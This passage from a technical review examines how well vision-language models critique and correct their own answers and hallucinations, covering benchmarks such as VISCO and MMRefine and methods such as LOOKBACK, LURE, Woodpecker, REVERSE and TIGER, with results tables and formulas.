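Size helped less on the perception questions, which are closest to hallucination. From the smaller to the larger model, F1 for spotting wrong final answers fell from 26% (8B) to 23% (76B) for InternVL2 and from 41% (7B) to 38% (72B) for Qwen2-VL, but rose from 12% to 44% for LLaVA-OV. Models of the same size within a family can also differ. Wu and colleagues tested two 7B versions of LLaVA-v1.6, and the one built on Vicuna had a critique score of 11.5, compared with 21.8 for the other.

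### Why critiques fail, and the LOOKBACK remedy

Most models were worse at checking what is in the image than at checking reasoning, whereas the human annotator was slightly better at checking the image. Wu and colleagues read 100 failed critiques and found that even on reasoning questions, 38% of the failures came from misreading the image and another 22% from both misreading it and reasoning badly.

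The models also tended to agree with whatever answer they received. All of them marked answers as wrong less often than the annotators did. Wu and colleagues suggest that ordinary training encourages this, because the examples mostly reward agreeing with the user.

A third problem is that models treat an error as if it affects steps that don't depend on it. In one example, step 4 of the reasoning contains a mistake, but step 5 depends only on step 3 and is correct. The model still marked step 5 as wrong. To test this more widely, Wu and colleagues had a language model insert an error into the middle of correct reasoning. The vision-language models then marked more of the unaffected sentences as wrong, especially those after the error.

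Their remedy, LOOKBACK, replaces the general request for a critique with a series of small checks:

1. The model takes each sentence of the answer and turns the claims in it into questions. "The toilet is directly behind the cat" becomes "Is the toilet directly behind the cat?"
2. It adds the original question to the list.
3. It answers every question from the image.
4. It compares these answers with the original reasoning and writes the critique.

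LOOKBACK needs no training, but it takes many more calls to the model. It raised the correction gain of InternVL2 8B from about 5.5 to 11.7, the same gain that the much larger InternVL2 76B achieved without it. The gain of InternVL2 26B rose from 6.0 to 14.4, and that of GPT-4o from 28.8 to 34.9. The 8B model's critique score on perception questions doubled, and the share of inputs it marked as wrong rose from 14% to 32%.

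A similar check works on a model's own descriptions. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example from LLaVA-1.5 7B, which described a wall clock in an image that had none but answered "No" when asked whether the image contained a clock. In the paper's test on 500 images, this kind of self-verification cut the share of the model's captions with an invented object from 49% to 36%. The metric, CHAIR, doesn't measure whether the captions also lost objects that were really there.

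Generated questions don't always help. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL 3B check its own answers by writing and answering questions about them. Accuracy on a general test of image questions was 51.7% with one question and 50.2% with three. When the model was instead asked directly to check its answer, accuracy ranged from 47.2% to 52.4% depending on the wording of the request. Wu and colleagues didn't test LOOKBACK on models smaller than 8B, and extra questions may cause a very small model to add more mistakes than it removes.

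### Errors in a model's own answers

The VISCO results may overstate how well models find their own errors, because most of the answers came from other models. The clearest demonstration of this problem is from text-only language models. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error in two places. In one version, the model's own reply begins with the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model has to continue from there. In the other, the statement is part of the user's message. Tsui defined a blind spot as

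$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

Tsui measures a model's blind spot as the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% over 14 open models and appeared across model sizes. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%, which suggests that the models often had the knowledge they needed. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that almost never show a writer correcting a mistake, and reduced it by 76% by fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of such corrections.

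Volcano's critique step is closer to the second version because the model receives its earlier answer as input and doesn't have to interrupt itself, which may avoid some of the blind spot. But Tsui also tested errors that text models had made naturally, and when these appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. Inserted errors are often much easier to catch than those a model makes itself.

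*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in vision-language models. Six open models of roughly 4B to 8B parameters answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. Each model also judged the wrong answers of all six without being told which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. At those odds, a model that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

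Because the author was hidden, the model can't simply be favouring an answer labelled as its own. It more likely misreads the same image in the same way twice. When Jin and colleagues fed the verdicts back to the models for five rounds, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The models they checked accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. The six models are too close in size to show whether a larger one would have less of this bias.

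### Newer vision-language models at several sizes

*MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models than VISCO's, which date from 2024, on 4,471 answers to over 500 kinds of task. Gemma-3 judged 55% of the answers correctly at 4B, 74% at 12B and 78% at 27B. Qwen2.5-VL scored 78% at 7B and 83% at both 32B and 72B. Zeng and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 30B for good critiques, but Qwen2.5-VL 7B judged answers as well as Gemma-3 27B. When GPT-4.1 graded the written critiques, Qwen2.5-VL 32B scored 8.2 and the 72B version 6.9, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the grader's preference for longer critiques.

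One of their tests, picking the better of two answers, resembles Volcano's decision step. Qwen2.5-VL 72B chose correctly 73% of the time between a poor answer and a medium one, but only 51% of the time, no better than chance, between a medium answer and a good one. Gemma-3 27B scored 62% on that second comparison. A first answer and its revision usually differ only in details, so even a large model may have difficulty picking the better one.

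Paik, Kim and Im (2025), in *MMRefine*, separately measured how often models find errors, fix them and raise false alarms. They gave 17 models 800 solutions to maths problems, half of them with images, and asked the models to check and repair each solution.

| Model | Wrong solutions flagged | Wrong solutions fully repaired | Right solutions flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 4B | 54.8% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
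| InternVL2.5 8B | 74.9% | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 84.4% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 80.3% | 21.4% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 79.7% | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 57.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 68.9% | 11.1% | 4.9% |

The larger InternVL2.5 models found and repaired more errors but also flagged more correct solutions as wrong. Repairs minus false alarms came to 3.4 points at 4B, −4.7 at 8B and 2.3 at 78B, so the smallest of the three did best overall. Qwen2-VL 7B repaired more errors than the 72B version, as it did in VISCO.

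Paik and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at repairing errors in text, while smaller ones are better at repairing errors about the image. The evidence for the second claim is thin. Some 7B models did beat much larger ones on spatial errors, but the reported percentages are consistent with a sample of only 26 such errors. On visual perception errors, which were more common, InternVL2.5 repaired 6% at 8B and 21% at 78B. They also point out that the image encoders may differ in size, so even models from the same family can differ in more than the backbone.

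Zhu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by keeping the answering model fixed and changing only the model that checked its answers. Qwen2.5-VL, at 3B or 7B, wrote an answer, and an InternVL3 model of 2B, 8B, 14B or 38B either accepted it or sent it back for another try. Larger checkers generally led to more accurate final answers. Since the same model wrote the first answers throughout, the improvement can't be due to better first answers. But the checker was a separate model, so the experiment doesn't capture the bias that Jin and colleagues found.

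Finding hallucinations in free text remains hard. In *HalluScope* (2026), the average detection F1 was 33% for Qwen3-VL 4B and 37% for the 8B version, compared with about 59% for two Gemini 3 models. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tests whether models can mark the exact hallucinated words in long captions. The model with the highest F1, Qwen3.5 397B, found 16% of those words, and only 15% of the words it marked were hallucinated. Qwen3.5 models from 9B upwards were good at detecting the same kinds of error, such as wrong materials and misread text. *HalDec-Bench* (2026) reports that models with better scores on MMMU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning about images, were not necessarily better at detecting hallucinations.

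### Gains that come from repaired formatting

Revision can also raise a model's score without changing its underlying answer. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) studied this in text-only models. A script usually extracts the final answer from a model's output and marks the output wrong if it can't find one, for instance because the output reached its length limit. If the revision states the same answer in a form the script can extract, the score rises as though the model had corrected an error.

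Chen and colleagues separated real corrections from formatting fixes by looking at cases where both the first answer and the revision were readable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, revision appeared to raise the accuracy of Qwen3.5 9B by 14.5 points, but only 0.8 points came from readable answers that changed. When the researchers forced a readable answer out of the reasoning the model had already written, the apparent gain shrank to 5.3 points. Some of the improvement may therefore have been real, but most of it came from fixing the format.

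Once Chen and colleagues had removed the formatting effect, the models from 4B to 12B rarely changed their answers and gained almost no accuracy, except for a few points on trivia questions. The 0.8B and 2B models changed many more answers and lost 2 to 5 points of accuracy in five of six tests. Chen and colleagues had only one model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from other differences between the models.

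The same thing could happen with images wherever a script parses the answers, as is often the case for POPE. MMHal-Bench is less exposed because GPT-4 grades the full text. VISCO requires critiques in a fixed format, so trouble with the format may explain some of the small models' low scores.

### Whether size changes the benefit

Correction gain doesn't depend on how good a model's own first answers are, because every model in VISCO works on the same pool. In actual use, that matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues give the formula for the change in accuracy when a model always adopts its revision:

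$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,d$$

The accuracy gained from revision depends on the share of first answers that are right, the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose a small model starts at 50% accuracy, fixes 20% of its errors and spoils 10% of its right answers, for a gain of 5 percentage points. A larger model that starts at 80%, fixes 30% and spoils 5% is better at both fixing errors and keeping right answers, but it gains only 2 points because it has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose.

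This can explain why some studies find larger benefits in smaller or weaker models. In *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026), which trains vision-language models to correct themselves using image tools, a 3B model benefited more than a 7B one. Among text-only models, self-critique training in *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models* (2026) added 2.5 points to a 0.5B model that started at 8% and 0.2 points to a 3B model that started at 60%, though the two came from different families. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) also found explicit critiques most useful for weaker text models. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), the strongest of five text models gained 1.4 points on a set of reasoning problems, while a weaker one gained 11.7. But a model can be too weak to benefit. One that did very badly at the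 word game Wordle didn't improve with a second try.

Size could therefore change the benefit of self-critique as well as the starting score. Whether the benefit grows or shrinks with size depends on whether better critiques outweigh the smaller number of errors left to fix. LLaVA-Critic suggests that training a 72B model to critique can help where the same training fails at 7B. There is little evidence on the difference between 7B and 13B, the two sizes of Volcano. LLaVA-v1.6 is the only family in VISCO with results for both sizes on both tasks, and its critique scores and correction gains barely differ between them. Lee and colleagues measured the contribution of each step only for Volcano 7B, so the effect of the loop itself at 13B is unknown.

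## Other ways to check and rewrite an answer

Volcano uses one model for every step and rewrites a whole answer at a time. In LURE and Woodpecker, both from October 2023, a separate corrector rewrites the finished answer instead. REVERSE (2025) trains a model to mark doubtful phrases as it writes them, so it can go back and try again. TIGER (2026) lists the facts in the image and the claims in the answer separately, then repairs the claims that fit the facts worst. The tests of REVERSE and TIGER are the most relevant to the question of backbones, because they apply the method to several starting models and compare each model's results with its own first answers.

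### LURE: a trained reviser

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) designed LURE around three patterns in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. Invented objects are often things that tend to appear with the other objects mentioned, and they often come late in the description. Other researchers also found these two patterns. The third is that the model usually gives invented objects a low probability.

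The training data for LURE reproduce these patterns. Zhou and colleagues took 5,000 images with correct descriptions and had GPT-3.5 add objects that would plausibly belong in the scene, as a fork would beside a plate of broccoli. They also replaced uncertain objects, and objects near the end of the description, with a placeholder meaning "I don't know". They then trained MiniGPT-4, a vision-language model with a 13B backbone, to restore the correct description from the image and the altered description.

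When LURE is used, another model first describes the image. LURE then replaces the objects that model named with low confidence or late in the description with the placeholder. The reviser replaces each placeholder with something from the image or removes it. The placeholder marks which objects to check but doesn't explain what is wrong, so LURE has no critique in Volcano's sense. It also has no decision step, so the revision always replaces the original.

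Zhou and colleagues tested LURE on descriptions from six models. The share of descriptions with an invented object (CHAIR_s) fell for all six, including from 71.2% to 18.8% for mPLUG-Owl and from 40.0% to 21.0% for InstructBLIP. The smallest drop, from 26.8% to 19.7%, was for MiniGPT-4, the model they built the reviser from. MiniGPT-4 had the fewest errors to correct, which could explain the smaller drop. A reviser may also miss more errors when it misreads images in the same way as the model that wrote the description, which would fit what Jin and colleagues found for models judging their own answers.

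Extra training data doesn't explain the improvement. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 on the reviser's data and had it describe images directly, its CHAIR_s rose to 31.0%. They also built a reviser from mPLUG-Owl, which cut MiniGPT-4's rate to 22.1%, nearly as low as the MiniGPT-4 reviser did. So a model that adds nonexistent objects to most of its own descriptions can still learn to correct another model's. Some of the reduction may come from the reviser deleting masked objects that were in the image, which CHAIR does not penalise.

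### Woodpecker: a detector and two other models

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, avoided training altogether and combined three existing models in five steps:

1. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo picks out the main objects in the answer.
2. It writes questions about their attributes, such as colour or position. A fixed template asks whether each object is present and how many there are.
3. Grounding DINO, an object detector, settles presence and number, and BLIP-2, a question-answering model for images, answers the other questions.
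4. The system turns the results into short claims, such as "There is no fork."
5. gpt-3.5-turbo rewrites the answer to agree with the claims and adds the coordinates of each object.

In Woodpecker, the model that rewrites the answer never receives the image, so all its information about the image comes from the other two models. This lets Woodpecker check the answer using different image encoders, which Volcano does not do.

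It also means that the corrected score depends more on the tools than on the starting model. On 300 POPE questions with randomly chosen absent objects, four models scored between 54.7% and 86.0% before correction and between 85.3% and 87.7% after it. MiniGPT-4 gained 31 points, while LLaVA, which was already nearly as accurate as the tools, gained less than 2. Yin and colleagues also replaced the starting model with a rule that always answers "yes". On questions about existence, number, position and colour from MME, a general benchmark, Woodpecker brought the rule's accuracy to 79.2%.

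Correction made three of the four models less likely to say that an object was present. In the same POPE test, mPLUG-Owl's recall fell from 94.7% to 78.0%, so its corrected answers missed more than a fifth of the objects that were present. MiniGPT-4 answered "yes" more often after correction, rising from 30% of the questions to 42%, and its recall rose from 34.7% to 77.3%. On MME, the detector accounted for most of the improvement on existence and counting questions, and BLIP-2 for most of the improvement on colour questions. Position questions improved much less.

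Woodpecker helps less when the starting model is stronger. In *Generate, but Verify* (2025), the paper that introduced REVERSE, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues ran Woodpecker on LLaVA-1.5 7B, and the share of invented objects fell only from 15.4% to 14.8%. They also list a score of 367 for Woodpecker on the four MME question types, against 648 for LLaVA-1.5 7B alone. Yin and colleagues had used Woodpecker to raise the older LLaVA from 422 to 565 on those types. If Woodpecker's tools largely determine the result, the corrected scores of 367 and 565 should be closer, so differences in how researchers ran it probably explain part of the gap.

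### REVERSE: marking doubtful phrases while writing

LURE and Woodpecker revise an answer only after it is complete. By then, one invented object may have led to others, because each new word depends on the words before it. REVERSE is designed to catch the first invented object before it leads to more.

Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues added three tokens to the model's vocabulary. SPAN opens a phrase that can be checked against the image, such as "a red plastic cup". The model closes the phrase with CN if it is confident and with UN if it is not. The system removes all three tokens before the user sees the answer.

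To teach the model to use these tokens, they marked up LLaVA-1.5's training data and created wrong versions of the answers. Simple rules changed yes/no answers and numbers, and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini changed most of the rest, for example turning "a red plastic cup" into "a green glass bottle". A wrong answer stops at the UN token, so no text continues from the error. The resulting 1.3 million samples contain 3.8 million correct answers and 2.9 million wrong ones.

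Ordinary training on this data would also teach the model to write the wrong phrases. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each token, therefore leaves them out:

$$L = -\sum_i m_i \log P(y_i \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here X is the image and question, and y_i is the i-th token of the answer. The weight m_i is 0 for the words between SPAN and UN, and 1 for all other tokens. If the picture shows a red cup, the wrong words "a green glass bottle" add nothing to the loss, but the UN after them still counts. The model still receives the wrong words as input, so it learns to flag them without learning to produce them.

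When the model answers a question, the system watches the probability of UN. This stays low even for invented objects, so waiting for the model to write UN would miss most errors. Instead the system steps in once the probability passes a threshold, τ. Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues set τ to 0.003 for the LLaVA models, so a 0.3% chance of UN is enough to send the model back. The fallback order is:

1. Return to the most recent CN and write the next phrase again. The system raises the temperature, which makes less probable words more likely, and adds a hint to the prompt listing the suspect phrases.
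2. After 10 failed attempts, return to the end of the previous sentence, since the problem may have begun earlier.
3. After 50 attempts in total, stop and return the answer with a warning that it contains a suspected hallucination.

REVERSE gives each phrase a single number instead of writing a critique, and the threshold replaces Volcano's decision step. Unlike Volcano, which compares two complete answers, REVERSE accepts the first new phrase that falls below the threshold, whether or not it is better than the old one.

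### What REVERSE gained on three starting models

The table gives results for captions of 500 MSCOCO images, plus coverage on AMBER. All figures are percentages.

| Starting model | Version | Invented objects (CHAIR_i) | Captions with an invented object (CHAIR_s) | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Without REVERSE | 15.4 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| | τ = 0.003 | 10.3 | 37.0 | 52.2 |
| | τ = 0.0003 | 6.1 | 13.6 | 26.9 |
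| LLaVA-MORE 8B | Without REVERSE | 14.4 | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| | τ = 0.003 | 12.2 | 42.4 | 54.8 |
| | τ = 0.0003 | 8.4 | 25.2 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Without REVERSE | 12.2 | 45.8 | 51.7 |
| | τ = 0.01 | 10.5 | 39.4 | 51.5 |

At the standard thresholds, REVERSE lowered the share of invented objects for all three models with almost no change in coverage. The relative reduction was 33% for LLaVA-1.5 and about 15% for the other two. For Qwen2.5-VL, the starting score of 12.2% lies just outside REVERSE's 95% confidence interval of 9.2% to 11.9%. On AMBER, the same model's CHAIR score fell only from 7.7% to 7.5%.

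LLaVA-MORE is roughly LLaVA-1.5 with the same image encoder and a newer backbone, Llama 3.1 8B. Without REVERSE, changing the backbone gave a 1.0-point improvement, which is smaller than the improvement from adding REVERSE to either model. With REVERSE, the older 7B backbone had the lower error rate. This doesn't necessarily mean that it checks itself better, because confidence scores from different models are not on a common scale, so the same threshold can be stricter for one model than for another.

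The comparisons are not perfectly matched. REVERSE was trained on about twice as much data as LLaVA-1.5, although the additional data was made from the same source. Qwen2.5-VL's developers have not released its instruction data, so Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100,000 LLaVA examples to create the baseline. The 12.2% figure refers to that fine-tuned version, not Qwen2.5-VL as released.

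An ablation on LLaVA-1.5 7B separates the effects of training and backtracking. Training alone lowered AMBER's CHAIR from 7.8% to 7.2%, and resampling lowered it further to 6.0%. So about a third of the gain came before the model made any corrections, compared with half in Volcano's much smaller test. Adding the hint to the prompt didn't reduce CHAIR further, but it raised coverage from 51.0% to 52.2%.

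Backtracking may be no better than training that only changes the first answer. HA-DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, scored 11.0% on LLaVA-1.5 7B, within REVERSE's confidence interval of 8.9% to 11.7%.

### The price of a strict threshold

Lowering the threshold tenfold greatly improves the hallucination scores but makes the descriptions less complete. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, the share of captions with an invented object fell to 13.6%, while AMBER coverage fell from 51.0% to 26.9%, so the descriptions mentioned only about half as many of the objects in the picture. LLaVA-MORE lost less coverage, but more of its errors remained.

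With the strict threshold, the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 0.30, compared with 0.47 at the standard threshold and 0.54 for LLaVA-1.5, but this benchmark doesn't measure coverage. On HaloQuest, another set of open questions about images, the strict threshold raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 10.7% to 58.8% on questions that the image doesn't contain enough information to answer. Accuracy fell from 39.5% to 18.7% on answerable questions that are visually difficult.

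Part of the improvement on open questions comes from an extra instruction. When REVERSE returned an empty answer, as it often did for questions with a false premise, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues asked it again, telling it to point out the false premise or missing information instead of answering. The starting models received only the benchmark's own prompts, so a fairer test would give them the same instruction whenever they seemed unsure.

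REVERSE did not help with yes/no questions. LLaVA-1.5 7B had an F1 of 85.9% on POPE with or without it, and LLaVA-MORE lost about two points on AMBER's yes/no questions. A one-word answer has no earlier phrase to return to and only one alternative to try.

### TIGER: separate lists of facts

REVERSE sees the preceding text when it judges each phrase, and Volcano sees the whole answer when it writes its critique. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, argue that showing the critic this text is a mistake. If an answer wrongly mentions a boat, a critic that has read it is more likely to interpret something in the picture as a boat, and may then confirm the error.

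Zhao and colleagues start with a photograph of a person wakeboarding, with no boat in view. The 7B model Qwen2.5-Omni wrote that the tow rope was attached to a boat when asked to describe the photograph, but said the rope was connected to an unseen source when asked to list individual facts. They repeated the comparison on images that lacked an object usually found in such scenes, such as a beach without an umbrella. Listing facts reduced mentions of the missing object by a factor of about 2.6.

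TIGER builds on this difference. It works with frozen models, meaning models used as they are with no further training:

1. The model lists the facts in the image as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (pot, is, silver). It does this once, without seeing any answer.
2. It answers the user's request in the normal way.
3. It breaks the answer into triples without looking at the image.
4. A fixed formula gives each claim in the answer a risk score by comparing it with the facts.
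5. The model receives the image, the answer and the riskiest fifth of the claims. It corrects claims that contradict the image, keeps those that the image supports and removes those it can't verify.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for up to five rounds.

The risk formula uses a small language model that rates how similar two pieces of text are, from 0 to 1. Let σ_s, σ_r and σ_o be the similarities of the subjects, relations and objects of a claim and a fact. Then

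$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sigma_s + \sigma_r + \sigma_o}{3} \qquad \text{conflict} = \frac{\sigma_s + \sigma_r}{2}\,(1 - \sigma_o)$$

A claim's support, s, is its similarity to the best-matching fact, and its conflict score, c, is its highest conflict with any fact. The risk is

$$r = (1 - s) + \lambda c$$

with λ = 0.5 for captions. Suppose the answer says that the pot is red, the fact list says that it is silver, and the similarity of "red" and "silver" is 0.4. The support is (1 + 1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.8, the conflict is 0.6, and the risk is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If the answer had said "silver" and no other fact conflicted, the risk would be 0.

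The formula treats any two different objects of the same relation as a conflict, even if both are true. If a man is holding a coffee and an umbrella, each claim raises the other's risk score. These false alarms do limited harm, since the model can keep a flagged claim after checking the image.

Claims can also get support from other claims about the same thing, at 70% strength for each step between them. This protects both true details that the fact list missed and invented ones. If the answer contains one well-supported claim about the pot, a wrong claim linked to it gets a support of at least 0.7. That may be one reason TIGER did slightly worse than the first answers on MMHal-Bench's attribute and counting questions, although it did better on the other six types. Zhao and colleagues scored those answers by their similarity to the reference answers and report no hallucination rate.

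They also prove a bound on the total risk R after T rounds:

$$\mathbb{E}[R^{(T)}] \le (1 - \alpha\varepsilon)^T R^{(0)} + \frac{\beta + \xi}{\alpha\varepsilon}$$

Here α is the share of claims repaired in each round, ε is the average fraction by which a repair lowers a claim's risk, β is the risk that repairs add elsewhere, and ξ is the risk from mistakes in listing claims. With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the first term shrinks by 10% per round, to 59% of its original size after five rounds. But the proof depends on the assumption that repairs help on average, and it concerns TIGER's own risk score, so it gives no independent reason to expect fewer hallucinations.

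### Do critiques repeat the error?

Zhao and colleagues tested their argument on Qwen2.5-Omni 7B with four levels of feedback and the same rewriting step. At the first level, the model only answered, and 7.0% of its captions contained an invented object. At the second, it wrote a plain critique and revised, and the rate rose to 8.0%. At the third, it received the two separately made lists of facts as text, and the rate returned to about 7.0%. The fourth level added the risk scores, which completes TIGER, and the rate fell to 5.0%.

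The evidence for the paper's title is a small rise from 0.070 to 0.080, or about 10 more faulty captions in 1,000. The standard deviation across three runs was 0.008 for the first answers alone. The critique did reduce the captions' similarity to human ones by a much wider margin. Every revision also replaced the previous answer. Lee and colleagues had already found that Volcano did worse than its own first answers under that condition, so the fault may lie as much in accepting every revision as in the critique.

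In a second test, Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 images that lacked a commonly expected object and counted how often the feedback itself mentioned that object. Plain critiques mentioned it in 5.0% of cases, feedback from the two fact lists in 4.0%, and TIGER's list of risky claims in 2.0%. The count relies on matching words, so a critique that correctly points out "there is no umbrella" counts as a mention. TIGER's feedback also covers only a fifth of the claims, which leaves fewer chances to mention the object. Making the lists separately, the step that tests the argument most directly, accounts for only one point of the three-percentage-point drop from plain critiques to TIGER.

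The model may also misread the image whether or not it has seen the answer. Separate lists wouldn't help with that, because the same image encoder supplies the facts. Zhao and colleagues found no advantage in using an outside detector, at least for common objects. When Grounding DINO supplied the image facts in place of Qwen2.5-Omni, TIGER scored 0.055, no better than with the model's own list.

TIGER also doesn't remove the problem completely. The model that rewrites the answer still reads the old answer and the image together.

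### Volcano's prompts without Volcano's training

Zhao and colleagues also compared TIGER with Volcano, but instead of using Volcano's trained weights, they gave its critique and revision prompts to the same frozen models they used for TIGER. Both methods therefore start from the same models, which is true of few comparisons with Volcano, but this tests Volcano's prompting and not its training. Their version also leaves out the decision step, so it always runs three rounds and keeps the last revision.

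The table shows the share of MSCOCO captions that mention an invented object. For Woodpecker, the model in each column replaces gpt-3.5-turbo, and Grounding DINO does all the visual checking.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 0.070 | 0.120 | 0.030 | 0.080 |
| Plain critique and revision | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.017 | 0.105 |
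| Volcano's prompts | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.025 | 0.080 |
| Woodpecker | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.011 | 0.060 |
| TIGER | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

The title says self-correction can amplify hallucination, and plain critique did so for two of the four models tested. It left the rate unchanged for GPT-5.5 and nearly halved it for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Volcano's prompts never raised the rate, but they clearly lowered it only for GPT-5.5. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, the starting model that Lee and colleagues used, the prompts lowered the rate from 0.060 to 0.040, and TIGER lowered it to 0.030.

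TIGER had the lowest rate in every column, although its lead over Woodpecker on Gemini was only 0.001. With the same detector, Woodpecker raised the rate for Qwen2.5-Omni but lowered it for the three proprietary models, perhaps because a 7B model is less reliable at rewriting text to fit a list of claims. GPT-5.5's first answers scored worse than Qwen2.5-Omni's, possibly because they named more objects and probably not because its vision is weaker.

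These figures aren't comparable with REVERSE's. Zhao and colleagues report a rate of 0.060 for LLaVA-1.5 7B on MSCOCO captions, while Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues report 50%. Zhao and colleagues limited captions to 128 tokens, but that alone probably can't explain an eightfold difference. Their scores for Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.070 per caption and 0.069 per object, are also odd. If each faulty caption had one invented object, the captions would average only about one countable object each, far fewer than a detailed description normally has. The differences between methods within the table may still hold, but the rates are weak evidence of how often these models hallucinate.

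### Running times

All of these repairs are slow. Zhao and colleagues timed them with Qwen2.5-Omni 7B on a single graphics processor.

| Method | Calls to the model | Seconds per caption | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 1 | 38.5 | 0.070 |
| TIGER, stopping early | 7.4 on average | 123 | 0.060 |
| TIGER, three rounds | 8 | 133 | 0.055 |
| TIGER, five rounds | 12 | 199.3 | 0.050 |
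| Volcano's prompts | 7 | 230.0 | 0.070 |
| Woodpecker | 4, plus the detector | 245.9 | 0.100 |

The re-run with Volcano's prompts took six times as long as a first answer, whereas Lee and colleagues measured the trained Volcano at about twice the time of LLaVA-1.5. Unlike the re-run, the trained model can stop as soon as it rejects a revision.

A much simpler method came close to TIGER. Qwen2.5-Omni wrote three captions, and a separate scoring model, VisualPRM, picked the best. This gave a rate of 0.060, the same as TIGER when it stopped early. The share of mentioned objects that were invented was 0.031, compared with 0.035 for the full five rounds of TIGER. Writing three captions would take about 116 seconds at the speed of a first answer, plus scoring time.

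## Training on corrections so that the answer itself improves

Volcano corrects an answer after writing it, which takes extra time on every question. Another option is to use corrections as training data. Some methods do this so that the model gets the answer right without a second pass. Others keep the second pass but reward the model for changes that improve the answer. Volcano's training may already have improved its first answers, which contained slightly less hallucination than LLaVA-1.5's.

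### Prompted corrections mostly did harm

He, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correction is More than Refinement*, first tested whether models could correct themselves without any training. They gave multiple-choice questions about images to LLaVA-1.5 7B, InternLM-XComposer-2-7B and MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5, an 8B model, then asked each model to review and improve its answer. One prompt told the model to find problems with the answer. The other three told it to look at the image again and check whether it had missed any details, misunderstood the context, or misread any part of the scene.

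Accuracy fell in 70 of 72 comparisons across three models, four prompts and six benchmarks. The two exceptions were a 3-point gain for MiniCPM on one benchmark and a 0.6-point gain for InternLM on another. Even with the prompt about missed details, which worked best overall, MiniCPM dropped from 61.7% to 48.5% on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes. Its accuracy was 39.2% after a second round of correction and 42.6% after a third.

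The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On RealWorldQA, LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 50.5% to 43.0% with the prompt about details, but to 17.8% with the prompt about context. A score that low suggests that some revisions may not have named a readable option.

The test had no decision step, and Volcano also got worse without one. Starting accuracy matters too. MiniCPM started with 75% of its answers right on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, so it had three times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to fix.

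### Turning corrections into preference pairs

He and colleagues then used the corrections, good and bad, as training data. They ran the prompt about missed details on about 27,000 questions and kept only the cases where either the first answer or the revision was right, but not both. Each of these cases gives a preference pair, with the right answer preferred over the wrong one. If a model first counts two chairs and then correctly counts three, the revision is preferred. If it changes a right answer to a wrong one, the first answer is preferred, so a harmful correction is as useful for training as a successful one.

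He and colleagues describe this as learning without external feedback. The model generated both answers, but sorting them depends on an answer key, so the model never has to evaluate which is better.

They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises this loss:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(R_c \mid Q, I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(R_c \mid Q, I)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(R_r \mid Q, I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(R_r \mid Q, I)}\right)\right]$$

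- Q is the question, I the image, R_c the preferred answer and R_r the rejected one.
- π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. Each fraction therefore measures how much more or less likely training has made that answer.
- β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to satisfy the loss.
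- σ is the sigmoid function, which converts the difference between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when that number is close to 1.
- 𝔼 means the average over all pairs.

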